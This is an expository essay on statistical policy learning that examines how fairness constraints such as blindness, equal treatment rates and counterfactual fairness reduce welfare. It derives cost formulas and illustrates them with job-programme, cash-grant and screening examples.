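# Do fairness constraints on learned policies cost welfare? Simulation evidence and its limits

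## Learned policies, fairness rules and how the cost is measured

Policy learning is a field of statistics, economics and computer science that uses data to choose rules for deciding who gets what. Athey and Wager (2017) give typical cases in *Efficient Policy Learning*: a doctor deciding which patients to refer for a risky operation, a company deciding which customers receive an offer, and a public agency deciding which students enter a programme or which restaurants to inspect. The decision maker has records of earlier decisions and their outcomes, and wants a better rule for future decisions. This rule, called a policy, maps what the decision maker knows about a person to an action, such as treat or do not treat.

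Any useful policy separates people who would benefit from people who would not. Decision makers often object when this separation follows sex, nationality or another sensitive attribute, and the law may forbid it. They can then require the policy to be fair across groups, but this rules out some policies, and the best one left may do less good on average. The size of the reported loss depends on the data, on which definition of fairness the researchers chose, and on what they divided the loss by.

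### From records to a rule

Take a person with covariates X (age, test scores, work history) and a sensitive attribute S. This person has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. Records only ever contain one of the two. The treatment effect τ(x, s) is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people who share the characteristics x and s. A policy π(x, s) gives each such person a probability of treatment, usually zero or one. The policy value is the average outcome if the policy assigned everyone:

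V(π) = E[π(X, S)·Y(1) + (1 − π(X, S))·Y(0)] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X, S)·τ(X, S)].

The term E[Y(0)] is the average outcome when nobody gets treatment, and no choice of policy changes it. The remaining term adds up a separate contribution from each kind of person, so the decision maker can maximise it by treating those with a positive effect and leaving out those with a negative one. Those with zero effect can be treated or not. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of the field, calls this rule the first-best policy. The outcome has to account for the cost of treatment, or the rule will treat people who gain less than their treatment costs. Athey and Wager therefore allow Y to stand for a person's benefit minus the cost of treatment.

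Hardly anyone deploys the first-best rule unchanged, because practitioners such as ambulance crews need a rule they can apply in the field, and budgets cap the number of places. Researchers therefore search within a restricted class of rules. A linear rule treats a person when a weighted sum of covariates passes a cut-off. A shallow decision tree uses a few yes-or-no comparisons in sequence. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) studies how to allocate unemployed people in Switzerland to labour market programmes. It uses shallow trees because a decision maker can follow their logic from top to bottom. Opocher gives an even simpler example from a trial of cash grants for small entrepreneurs in the Indian city of Amravati. The rule gives grants to those who are older than 29.5 and whom their peers rank above the 71st percentile.

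Restricting the class of rules also has a statistical justification. A richer class contains a better best rule, but a search through it is more likely to pick a rule that looks good by luck. Opocher reviews the central result, published by Kitagawa and Tetenov in 2018, which concerns regret, the gap in value between the best rule in the class and the rule chosen from the data. Under their method, the worst-case average regret shrinks in proportion to √(v/n), where n is the number of records and v measures the flexibility of the class (roughly, the largest number of people it can sort into treated and untreated in every possible way). Halving that bound takes four times as many records. The bound covers only the gap to the best rule in the class, so a rule chosen from a very crude class can have tiny regret and still produce far less value than "treat when the effect is positive".

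### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has used

To compare policies, an analyst has to estimate V for policies nobody has tried, using outcomes observed under a different policy. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) set out the usual estimators in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*.

With an outcome model, the analyst fits a regression that predicts the outcome from X, S and the action. The analyst then uses it to predict the outcome for each person in the records under the action the new policy would choose, and averages these predictions, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the regression predicts.

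Weighting does not require a regression. The analyst keeps only the people who received the action that the new policy would give them, and weights each one by the inverse of the probability of receiving it. In the Amravati trial, one entrepreneur in three received a grant, so a recipient whom the new rule would also fund counts three times, and a non-recipient whom it would also pass over counts one and a half times. The analyst must know or estimate these probabilities, and very small ones produce very large weights, so a handful of people can largely determine the result.

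The doubly robust score combines the two methods. It starts from the outcome model's prediction and, for people whose recorded action matches the new policy, adds the gap between actual and predicted outcome, weighted as before. These gaps average out to zero if the model is right, and they remove its error if the model is wrong but the weights are right. Athey and Wager prove that choosing the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate keeps regret on the order of √(v/n) even when the treatment probabilities are not known in advance, provided the errors of the two fitted models together shrink fast enough.

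All of this assumes that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the action the person received, that every kind of person had some chance of either action, and that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared (unconfoundedness). Randomisation secures the last two; an analyst using ordinary administrative records has to argue for them. Without them, as Bearth and colleagues note, V is a predictive score that may differ from the policy's real value. One person's treatment must also leave other people's outcomes unchanged, which may not hold even in a trial. Opocher points out that entrepreneurs in Amravati sell in the same local markets, so one trader's grant may reduce a neighbour's profits.

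These worries don't apply to simulations, because the researcher writes the data-generating process and can make every assumption true. The researcher can also compute the true value of any policy, as Frauen and colleagues do when they compare their learned policies with an "oracle" with access to the true outcome functions.

### Fairness in who gets treated

Blindness, the simplest requirement, means that people with the same covariates get the same action, so π(x, 0) = π(x, 1) for every x. Two applicants with the same test score then have the same chance of admission, whatever their sex. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, observe that a decision maker can ensure this by searching only among rules that leave S out. The analyst may still use S when estimating treatment effects.

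Equal treatment rates require a policy to treat the same share of each group. Bearth and colleagues illustrate this with two programmes for the unemployed. Suppose women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. A policy that maximises expected employment would send every woman to vocational training and every man to computer courses, while equal treatment rates would require the same mix of programmes for both groups.

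Neither requirement implies the other. If 50% of men and 30% of women score above 60, a blind rule that admits everyone above 60 admits the two groups at those unequal rates. A school could instead admit the top 40% of each sex, which would equalise the rates, but the cut-offs would differ, so a man and a woman with the same score could get different decisions. Bearth and colleagues use a similar method. They replace each covariate with the person's rank within their own group, learn a tree on the ranks, and translate the thresholds back into the original units, which yields a separate tree for each group. Because they adjust the covariates one at a time, combinations of covariates can still carry some information about the group, so the rates may not match exactly. They also concede that equal rates are sometimes a poor goal, since a course in the local language helps many foreigners but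 only delays a native speaker's search for work.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would receive the same action had they belonged to the other group, with any covariates that group membership causally affects changed accordingly. Bian and colleagues imagine an applicant, Nancy, who has a test score of 59 but would have scored 50 had she been male, because of the downstream effects of gender. A counterfactually fair policy gives a woman with a score of 59 the same chance of admission as a man with a score of 50.

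Applying counterfactual fairness requires a model of how group membership affects the covariates. Bian and colleagues assume that each covariate is a group average plus an individual deviation; the counterfactual changes the average and keeps the deviation. In their simulation, moving someone from group 0 to group 1 adds 0.45 to one covariate and 0.85 to the other. A counterfactually fair policy can then depend only on the individual deviations. Because these have the same distribution in both groups in the simulation, the policy also treats equal shares of both groups. Counterfactual fairness can conflict with blindness, however. If the only covariate is a test score and women average nine points more than men, counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for a woman with 59 and a man with 50. Blindness requires the same decision for that man and a woman with 50, whom counterfactual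 fairness in turn matches with a man with 41. This continues down the scale, so the only cut-off rules that satisfy both requirements admit everybody or nobody.

The names that papers give to these requirements are unreliable. Bian and colleagues call blindness "equal opportunity", which in the older literature on classification usually means that, among people who merit a positive decision, each group receives it at the same rate. The term "action fairness" is even less reliable. Bian and colleagues use it as a heading for both blindness and counterfactual fairness, while for Bearth and colleagues it means that treatment is independent of S, which for a yes-or-no treatment amounts to equal rates across groups. Frauen and colleagues require both that the policy not use S and that its decisions be statistically independent of S. But their verbal explanation, that people who differ only in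 the sensitive attribute receive the same decision, describes only blindness. Bearth and colleagues attribute their definition to Frauen and colleagues, but they keep only the independence requirement, and their final trees use S.

The double demand is strict but can sometimes be met. In the simulation design of Bian and colleagues, the combination 0.85·X₁ − 0.45·X₂ cancels the shift between the groups, so a rule that uses only this combination ignores S and is independent of it. Such a rule may still perform poorly, because it discards everything else in X. Below, "action fairness" refers to any requirement on who receives the treatment, and specific requirements are called by their own names.

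### Fairness in how people fare

Outcome fairness is defined by the average outcome in each group under the policy π, written V₀(π) and V₁(π). The equal-value form, which Frauen and colleagues call envy-free fairness, requires the two averages to differ by no more than a tolerance α. The max-min form selects the policy that maximizes the average outcome of the worse-off group.

Max-min fairness does not reduce welfare if the policy may use S and the policy class contains every possible rule. In that case, treating whenever the effect is positive maximises each group's average outcome, and therefore the lower of the two. Frauen and colleagues prove this as a lemma and conclude that max-min fairness is useful only in combination with action fairness.

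In their simulated lending data, the unrestricted policy has a value of 0.74 for group 0 and 1.46 for group 1. The best policy that satisfies their version of action fairness leaves group 1 at 1.46 and lowers group 0 to 0.01. Adding the max-min requirement brings both groups to 0.73. Compared with the unrestricted policy, group 0 is then about where it started and group 1 has lost half its value. It is hard to call this a gain for anyone unless equality between the groups matters in itself.

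Equal value may also be impossible to achieve. Bian and colleagues use a stricter, person-level version, which requires people with the same covariates to have the same expected outcome in both groups, and they work out when a policy can achieve it. Roughly, the sensitive attribute's effect on the outcome must not be too large relative to the treatment's. If group 1 does better under its worse action than group 0 does under its better one, no assignment can equalise their expected outcomes. They also allow the fairness requirement to apply to a different outcome from the one the decision maker maximises. For example, an insurer may maximise revenue while the requirement applies to customers' welfare.

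Viviano and Bradic, whose work Opocher summarises, proceed in the opposite order. They first keep only the policies under which neither group can gain without the other losing, and then choose the least unfair of these. Within the class of policies they search, this rules out making one group worse off without benefiting the other. But it does not measure how much value a fixed fairness requirement takes away.

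### One loss, three percentages

The cost of fairness is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best policy that meets the fairness requirement. It is measured in the units of the outcome, such as months of work, rupees of profit or years of life. Researchers usually want a percentage, and at least three denominators are reasonable.

One possible denominator is the total value of the best policy. This is the convention behind the "price of fairness", a term that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced in 2011. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, describe it as the relative loss of efficiency compared with the solution that maximises total utility. Another denominator is the gain over treating nobody. Athey and Wager define the value V of a binary treatment policy as this gain, so a percentage loss in V uses this denominator. The last is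 the targeting gain, the value of the best policy minus the value of the best uniform policy, which gives everyone the same action.

An invented example based on the two programmes above shows how much the percentages can differ. Half of the unemployed are women and half are men, and the job centre records nothing else about them. The outcome is months in work over the next three years. Without a programme, both groups average 20 months. Vocational training raises the average to 23 for women and 22 for men, while computer courses raise it to 22 for women and 23 for men.

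The best policy sends women to vocational training and men to computer courses, for an average of 23 months. Sending everyone to the same programme gives 22.5. If treatment rates must be equal, the same share p of each group goes to vocational training. Women then average 22 + p months and men 23 − p, so the overall average is 22.5 whatever p is. A rule that ignores sex also gives 22.5, because it has no other characteristic to base assignments on. Either fairness constraint therefore lowers the average by half a month.

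| Denominator | Size in months | Cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the best policy | 23.0 | 2.2% |
| Gain over treating nobody | 3.0 | 16.7% |
| Targeting gain | 0.5 | 100% |

Fairness reduced welfare by about 2%, which can also be accurately described as eliminating the entire gain from individual assignment.

The percentages always rise in this order if the average outcome without treatment is positive and the cost is not zero. Treating nobody is itself a uniform policy, so the targeting gain cannot exceed the gain over treating nobody, and that gain is smaller than the total.

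The total value is the weakest of the three denominators for most learned policies, because it depends on where the outcome scale starts. If the 100 months everyone had already worked were added to their outcomes, the 2.2% would fall to 0.4%, although the programmes and the other two percentages would not change. In an insurance application by Bian and colleagues, the estimated value of the best policy is −9.38, and a percentage of that has no clear meaning. The total is easier to defend where the outcome has a natural zero, as with life-years from a donated kidney, and Cao and colleagues can then prove general limits on the loss. For example, with two parties who have equal maximum utilities, proportional fairness (the allocation that maximises the sum of the logarithms of utilities) reduces the total by at most 6.7%. But a policy can stay within even a bound this tight and still lose most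 of what targeting adds.

The targeting gain is a natural scale for the welfare loss from action fairness. A uniform policy is blind, treats groups at equal rates and is counterfactually fair. So if the class of rules includes the uniform policies, the loss from any one of these requirements lies between zero and the whole targeting gain. Outcome fairness has no such ceiling, because a uniform policy can leave groups with very different outcomes. In the job centre example, the unrestricted policy gave both groups 23 months, so requiring outcome fairness would have caused no welfare loss. Sending everyone to vocational training satisfies action fairness but puts women a month ahead of men.

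The drawback of the targeting gain is that it can be close to zero or impossible to estimate precisely. In the Amravati trial, Opocher estimates average profits of 4,197 rupees with no grants, 5,490 with grants for everyone and 5,218 under the targeted rule. The targeted rule therefore gains 1,021 rupees over paying nobody but loses 271 relative to paying everybody, and the standard error on that loss is 493. Dividing a fairness cost by the second difference would be meaningless. These profits also exclude the cost of the grants, which are 6,000 rupees each. The targeted rule costs only a quarter as much as paying everyone, so the ranking could change once that cost is subtracted.

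### Why the cost cannot be negative

Let Π be the class of rules and Π_F the rules in it that meet the fairness requirement. The best rule in Π_F is also in Π, so its value cannot exceed that of the best rule in Π, and the cost is zero or more. The cost is zero when a best rule in Π is already fair. This holds for any groups, treatment or kind of fairness. The oracle policies of Frauen and colleagues fit this result, with a value of 1.24 without restriction and 1.03 under action fairness.

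The comparison requires the same objective, the same policy class and the true V on both sides. When a study reports that fairness raised welfare, one of these conditions has usually not been met. The objectives differ if researchers fit the unrestricted policy to revenue and then judge both policies on customer welfare. A difference in class can be harder to notice. The fair trees of Bearth and colleagues have different thresholds for each group, which an ordinary tree on covariates without S cannot reproduce, so a fair tree could in principle beat the best ordinary one. Similarly, Bian and colleagues note that their regret measure can be negative because the two policies it compares are optimised over different sets.

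Sampling error is probably the most common reason. Outside a simulation, researchers can only maximise an estimate of V, so a restriction can help by accident when it keeps the search away from rules that merely fit the noise. The Amravati figures show the same effect with no fairness rule involved. A rule with an age cut-off and a rank cut-off can pay everyone if both cut-offs are low enough, so in the population the best such rule is at least as good as universal grants. Yet the rule chosen on the training data came out 271 rupees lower than universal grants on the held-out data.

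## How differences in treatment effects between groups set the cost

Whether requiring equal treatment rates reduces welfare depends on the share of each group that would gain from treatment. If 55% of men and 45% of women would gain from a programme, the best policy treats the two groups at those rates. To equalise the rates, the decision maker has to turn away some men who would gain, enrol some women who would lose, or do both. The welfare loss therefore depends on how many people's treatment changes and on the size of the treatment effects for those people.

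Such gaps are normal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that risk distributions usually differ between groups, so a single cut-off selects a different share of each. Treatment effects usually differ between groups too, so a single cut-off on them has the same result.

### A threshold for each group

Assume for now that the policy may use S and that the class of rules is unrestricted. To find the best policy with equal treatment rates, first fix a common rate r. Within each group, the best policy treats the share r of members with the largest effects. Each group therefore has its own threshold t_s, and the policy treats a member of group s when τ(x, s) > t_s.

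It remains to choose r. Write p₀ and p₁ for the groups' shares of the population. Raising r by a small amount ε brings in ε·p₀ more people from group 0 and ε·p₁ more from group 1. These people sit right at their group's threshold, so the policy value changes by ε·(p₀·t₀ + p₁·t₁). At the best r, a small change in either direction brings no gain, and so

p₀·t₀ + p₁·t₁ = 0.

If effects are spread continuously and the best rate is neither zero nor one, only one rate satisfies this equation, because both thresholds fall as r rises. The fairness requirement moves both thresholds away from zero, raising the threshold for the group that had the higher treatment rate and lowering it for the other group.

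Group thresholds are an old result in the classification literature. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied which defendants a court should detain before trial. They showed that a single risk threshold maximises public safety, whereas several fairness definitions require race-specific thresholds. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived a similar pair of thresholds for approximate fairness. In their problem, the probability that a person belongs to the positive class, minus a cost parameter, replaces the treatment effect. If the cost parameter in their fairness measure equals the share of group 1, their thresholds also satisfy the equation above.

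*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses diabetes screening to show how equalising screening rates can harm some patients in every group. Screening is worthwhile when a patient's risk exceeds 1.5%. That is true of 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients, or about 85% overall. To screen 85% of each group, a clinic has to lower the risk threshold for White patients and raise it for the others. Some White patients then undergo screening that isn't worthwhile, and some patients in the other groups miss screening that is.

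### Why small gaps are cheap to close

The first decisions to change are those with the least at stake. A patient with a risk of 1.6% gains almost nothing from screening, so not screening them does little harm. The harm grows as the threshold moves further.

This can be turned into a formula. Let g be the gap in treatment rates under the best policy, with group 1 ahead, and let f_s be the density of treatment effects at zero in group s. A density of 0.5 means that about 5% of the group has an effect between 0 and 0.1. Raising the threshold in group 1 from zero to t₁ removes treatment from a share f₁·t₁ of that group, and lowering it in group 0 adds a share f₀·|t₀|. Equal rates require these two changes to close the gap:

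f₁·t₁ + f₀·|t₀| = g.

The earlier equation says that p₁·t₁ and p₀·|t₀| are the same number. Call it λ. Solving for it gives λ = g·p₀·p₁ / (p₁·f₀ + p₀·f₁). In each group, the people whose treatment changes have effects spread evenly between zero and the threshold, so they lose |t_s|/2 on average. Adding up these losses over both groups gives ½·λ·g, or

cost ≈ ½ · p₀ · p₁ · g² / (p₁·f₀ + p₀·f₁).

The welfare loss grows with the square of the gap because a wider gap changes more decisions, including decisions about people with more at stake. The formula is exact when, for example, the two groups are equal in size and treatment effects are spread evenly over an interval of length 2 (a density of 0.5), centred at +g in group 1 and −g in group 0.

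| Gap in treatment rates | Thresholds | People whose treatment changes | Average loss among them | Cost | Cost as share of targeting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | +0.4 and −0.4 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 13.8% |

Closing a gap four times as wide loses sixteen times as much welfare, and closing only half of a gap loses a quarter as much as closing all of it. Menon and Williamson prove more generally that, for fairness measures of this type, the loss is a convex function of the fairness demanded, so each equal step toward fairness adds at least as much loss as the one before.

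The formula also shows that a small average cost can hide a large loss for one group. If the gap stays at 0.4 and the densities at 0.5, but group 1 makes up only 10% of the population, the cost falls from 0.04 to 0.0144. The thresholds become 0.72 for the minority and −0.08 for the majority, so 36% of the minority lose treatment while 4% of the majority gain it. The average loss is 0.13 per minority member and less than 0.002 per majority member.

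With more than two groups and equal densities f, the welfare loss is approximately the size-weighted variance of the groups' treatment rates divided by 2f. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that when people have several sensitive attributes, the best fair classifier still adjusts the unconstrained classifier's threshold, but the adjustment can vary from person to person.

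### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the density stays roughly constant between zero and the new thresholds. Its accuracy can be checked for two groups of equal size whose effects are normally distributed with means of +m and −m and a standard deviation of 1. With m = 0.25, the gap is about 0.20 and the exact cost is 0.0124, against 0.0126 from the formula. With m = 1, the gap is 0.68 and the exact cost is 0.184, but the formula gives 0.241. With m = 2, the formula gives more than three times the exact cost.

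It fails completely when nobody has an effect near zero. In the job centre described earlier, vocational training adds a month of work for every woman and takes away a month for every man, compared with computer courses. Every ten percentage points by which the centre narrows the gap therefore costs the same 0.05 months. Menon and Williamson draw the same contrast for classifiers. They find that the cost rises in a straight line once it is above zero if the features determine every person's class, but follows a curve if the probability of belonging to the positive class changes gradually.

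How fast the cost rises therefore depends on how many people have effects close to zero. *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (Kim and Zubizarreta, 2023) describes this with a margin condition: the share of people with effects within t of zero shrinks at least as fast as t^α. If it shrinks at exactly that rate in both groups, the cost of closing a small gap g grows like g^(1 + 1/α). A constant density means α = 1, so the cost grows with the square of the gap. When α is large, hardly anyone has an effect near zero, and the cost is almost proportional to the gap.

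The paper's own simulation is at the other extreme. The treatment effect is X₂³/2, where X₂ is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0. Cubing a small number makes it much smaller, so many people have effects near zero. Here α is 1/3, and the welfare loss from closing a small gap would grow with the fourth power of the gap. The simulation's equations imply that the best policy treats 84% of group 1 and 16% of group 0. The best policy with equal treatment rates treats half of each group, by raising the cut-off on X₂ from 0 to 1 in group 1 and lowering it from 0 to −1 in group 0. This closes a gap of 68 percentage points and lowers welfare by 0.048, which is 4.6% of the targeting gain.

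If the treatment effect is X₂ instead of X₂³/2, both policies treat exactly the same people as before, but the welfare loss rises to 31.6% of the targeting gain. Treatment rates alone therefore cannot distinguish the two designs.

Kim and Zubizarreta report a larger welfare loss, 0.13, at their strictest setting. They require the average estimated effect to be equal in both groups, which constrains the policy only indirectly, and they warn that the policy may be less fair than the estimates. The shape of their results still fits the theory. Across 500 simulated datasets, unfairness at first falls with no noticeable loss of welfare, but then each further reduction lowers welfare by a rapidly growing amount.

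If the budget runs out before everyone with a positive effect has been treated, the best policy treats people whose effect is above some positive cut-off, and f_s is the density at that cut-off instead of at zero. Each place given to one group must now come from the other, so the welfare loss becomes ½·p₀·p₁·g²·(p₀/f₁ + p₁/f₀). This equals the earlier formula when the two densities are equal and is higher otherwise.

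### When the cost is exactly zero

A best policy treats everyone with a positive effect and may treat or leave out people with zero effect. The share it treats in each group can therefore fall anywhere from the share with a positive effect to the share with a positive or zero effect. Requiring equal treatment rates lowers welfare exactly when the two groups' ranges do not overlap. The ranges always overlap when effects have the same distribution in both groups. They also overlap when everyone gains, since the best policy then treats everyone.

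Blindness lowers welfare only if, among people with the same covariates, the treatment helps one group and harms the other. This does not happen in Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation, because the effect does not depend on S once X₂ is known, but requiring equal treatment rates still lowers welfare there. In other cases, blindness lowers welfare and equal rates do not. Suppose that women with test scores above 50 gain from a course and other women lose, while the opposite is true for men. If half of each sex scores above 50, the best policy treats half of each, so it already satisfies equal rates. But a blind policy has to treat men and women with the same score alike, which helps one and harms the other. If the gains and losses are all the same size and there are as many men as women at every score, blindness eliminates the whole gain from targeting.

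A researcher can satisfy both conditions by letting S shift the baseline outcome but not the treatment effect, and by giving both groups the same distribution of effects. In such a simulation, an exact method will find that neither requirement reduces welfare, whatever the sample size. The size of the baseline disadvantage doesn't matter either, because no policy changes the baseline. If S also leaves the covariates unchanged, counterfactual fairness won't reduce welfare either.

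*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves that, when equal rates are required only within a tolerance, an unconstrained optimal classifier is also the best fair classifier if its gap between groups is already within that tolerance. Menon and Williamson relate the range of tolerances that leave the optimum unchanged to how well the features predict the sensitive attribute and whether they predict it for the same inputs as they predict the target. A feature that separates men from women but has little to do with who should receive a positive decision creates little conflict.

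### Why almost every distribution has some cost

These conditions may seem too special to matter outside simulations. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove a result that appears to confirm this. They consider a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants, and whose policy is judged by several people. The judges may disagree about how much racial diversity is worth, but they must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each racial group. The value of admitting an applicant must also vary continuously across applicants, without large clusters at one value.

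The theorem covers three kinds of causal requirement:

- Counterfactual equalized odds demands equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness demands equal rates among applicants who have the same pair of potential outcomes and, if the college wishes, share certain covariates.
- Path-specific fairness prevents race from influencing decisions along chosen causal routes, such as through test scores. Counterfactual fairness is the version that blocks every route.

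For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that meets one of these requirements is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning the college could adopt another policy within its budget that every judge strictly prefers.

If there are finitely many combinations of characteristics and outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to one, and all such lists form a geometric shape. "Almost every" then means that the exceptions to the theorem have zero volume in that shape, so a point drawn at random from it, using any smooth probability density, has zero probability of being an exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues use the mathematical theory of prevalence to extend this idea to continuous characteristics, where ordinary volume is not available.

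The proof for counterfactual equalized odds shows where the exceptions come from. An undominated policy must use a threshold in each group. Requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate ties one group's threshold to the other's, and the budget then determines both. The policy must also produce equal rates among applicants who would not graduate. With both thresholds already fixed, it can do so only by coincidence, and a small change to the distribution makes those rates unequal.

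The same reasoning applies to the zero-cost condition for equal treatment rates. If effects vary continuously, the groups must have exactly the same share of people with a positive effect, and almost no pair of distributions meets this condition. But when the shares nearly match, the cost is tiny. In the evenly spread design above, treatment rates of 50.0% and 50.1% imply a cost of 0.00000025. The theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues establishes that a better policy exists but gives no lower limit on how much better it is. Its "almost every" includes distributions with a cost in the seventh decimal place as well as those where the fairness constraint eliminates the entire welfare gain.

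Counterfactual fairness is an exception, because a tiny change in the distribution can turn a small welfare loss into a large one. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 college applicants whose race affects their educational opportunities, which in turn affect their test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Exact counterfactual fairness permits only a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission.

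This is because the applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average over all the scores that the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. If every score is possible, the average can reach the maximum only if everyone in the other group has the maximum chance. By the same reasoning, everyone else must have it too. If the college also recorded applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, the college could admit by age but still not by test score.

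This argument fails if a change of race would shift every score by the same fixed amount, because a college could then use two thresholds separated by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this case and expect it to be rare in practice, but Bian and colleagues assume fixed shifts in the simulation described earlier. If the shifts also varied randomly, however slightly, so that every value became possible, exact counterfactual fairness would allow only uniform policies, which lose the whole targeting gain. A requirement that tolerated small average deviations would avoid this sudden loss, because with only a little randomness the two-threshold policy would still be almost fair. So a small simulated welfare loss from counterfactual fairness may depend entirely on the assumption of fixed shifts.

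The theorem assumes judges who care only about how admissions affect graduation and diversity. It does not show that someone who thinks race should not influence a decision, whatever the results, would prefer the alternative policy. The theorem also does not cover a requirement of equal treatment rates. When the budget binds, a policy with equal rates and a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group may produce fewer graduates than the unconstrained optimum, but a judge who values diversity enough can still rank it first.

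### Which data create a conflict

The gap in treatment rates depends both on the people and on what the decision maker has recorded about them. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, note that even a policy based on the true effects can serve groups unequally, because the covariates may predict treatment response more accurately in one group than in the other.

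Suppose a course gives one extra month of work to 40% of the people in each group and nothing to the rest, and costs the equivalent of half a month per person enrolled. In group 1, the records identify who would benefit, so the best policy enrols that 40%. In group 0, the records are uninformative, so everyone has an expected net effect of −0.1 months and the best policy enrols nobody. If the groups are the same size, the best way to equalise enrolment rates is to enrol 40% of group 0 at random. This lowers average welfare by 0.02 months per person across the population, a fifth of the gain from targeting. Equally informative records for group 0 would remove both the gap in enrolment and the welfare loss, even though the course's effect on each person would be the same.

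In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) centre their theory on the available information. They measure fairness by the gap between the groups' average losses, so their measure concerns outcomes rather than equal treatment rates. They then find the best algorithm for each group. The inputs are group-balanced if each group does better than the other under its own best algorithm, and group-skewed if the same group does better under both.

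Suppose the job centre may not use sex to assign people to programmes. Sending everyone to vocational training is best for women and puts them ahead, while sending everyone to computer courses is best for men and puts men ahead, so the inputs are balanced. If men's baseline were five months higher, men would be ahead under either programme, and the inputs would be skewed. This would not affect the cost of equal treatment rates, but it would create a conflict over outcomes.

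With balanced inputs, the only trade-off is between one group's welfare and the other's, so a policy that makes both groups worse off is never justified, however much the decision maker cares about equality. Such a policy can be justified when the inputs are skewed, because the frontier of defensible policies may then include some that harm both groups but harm the better-off group more. In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026, Liang and colleagues state that reducing accuracy for both groups in the name of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. Whether anyone wants such a policy is an empirical question. They cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of money that left nobody better off and somebody worse off.

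In Liang and colleagues' examples, inputs are balanced if the covariates predict equally well in both groups but relate to outcomes differently. Inputs are skewed if the relationship is the same but outcomes are noisier in one group. They are also skewed if any algorithm is allowed and group membership adds no information beyond the covariates, unless the groups already fare equally well. This case includes every policy that may use S freely. One algorithm is then best for both groups, so the only way to narrow a remaining gap is to make the better-off group worse off. Of two healthcare datasets they examined, one had skewed inputs and the other was a borderline case of balance.

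Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the threshold result to other definitions of fairness. They consider yes-or-no decisions that depend on a person's probability of success, such as the probability of repaying a loan. They prove that group-specific thresholds on this probability give the best achievable combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision maker. This holds for partial as well as full fairness, and for goals such as helping the worst-off group.

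If fairness concerns the benefit or harm that people receive from a decision, the best policy may accept people below a threshold and reject those above it, even though those above have better prospects. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar result for online advertising, where reversed thresholds can be optimal if the success rate among people who receive a positive decision must be equal across groups. Equal treatment rates never require reversed thresholds. The quadratic formula relies on this because it assumes that the people with the smallest effects lose treatment first.

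Wilms and Heitz also show that locating this frontier requires only the distribution of success probabilities within each group, not a perfect prediction of each individual's success. Similarly, the cost of equal treatment rates depends only on each group's share of the population and its distribution of treatment effects. Researchers who publish simulations could report these distributions alongside the cost, so that readers can see whether the cost was low because the groups were alike or because most of the changed decisions made little difference to welfare.

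## When choosing individually adds little to welfare

Fairness constraints can also reduce welfare only slightly because choosing a treatment for each person adds little to it. If a programme helps nearly everyone, the decision maker can enrol everyone, and the groups then get the same treatment however much they differ.

### A ceiling on the cost of action fairness

A uniform policy meets every form of action fairness, so action fairness can never reduce welfare by more than the targeting gain, as long as the class of rules includes the uniform policies. This limit holds for any number of groups and actions, even if the decision maker imposes blindness, equal treatment rates and counterfactual fairness at once.

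When the choice is between treating and not treating, and the treatment helps on average, the best uniform policy treats everyone. The best policy overall leaves out only the people whom the treatment harms, so the targeting gain is the share of people harmed multiplied by their average harm. Suppose a course adds four months of work on average, but 3% of people would lose half a month each. The targeting gain is then 0.015 months per person. No form of action fairness can reduce average welfare by more than that, even if all the people harmed are women.

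The ceiling falls quickly as the average effect grows. The third column below gives the targeting gain when effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one month.

| Average effect (months) | People harmed | Targeting gain (months) | Largest gain under any distribution (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.009 | 0.118 |
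| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.081 |

When the average effect is two months, action fairness can reduce the welfare gain over treating nobody by at most 0.4%. In a simulation of such a population, this limit holds however the researcher makes the groups differ.

The last column comes from a theorem that Sánchez-Becerra (2023) proves in *Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning*. If effects have mean m and variance v across people with different recorded characteristics, the targeting gain is at most

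½ · (√(v + m²) − |m|),

which is never more than half the standard deviation. A short argument gives the same result. The larger of τ and zero equals (τ + |τ|)/2, so the targeting gain is half the difference between the average of |τ| and |m|. The average of |τ| cannot exceed the square root of the average of τ², which is √(v + m²). The two are equal only when everyone's effect has the same size, as in the invented job centre, where the choice between programmes was worth one month to every woman and minus one month to every man. That example therefore had the largest targeting gain possible for its standard deviation.

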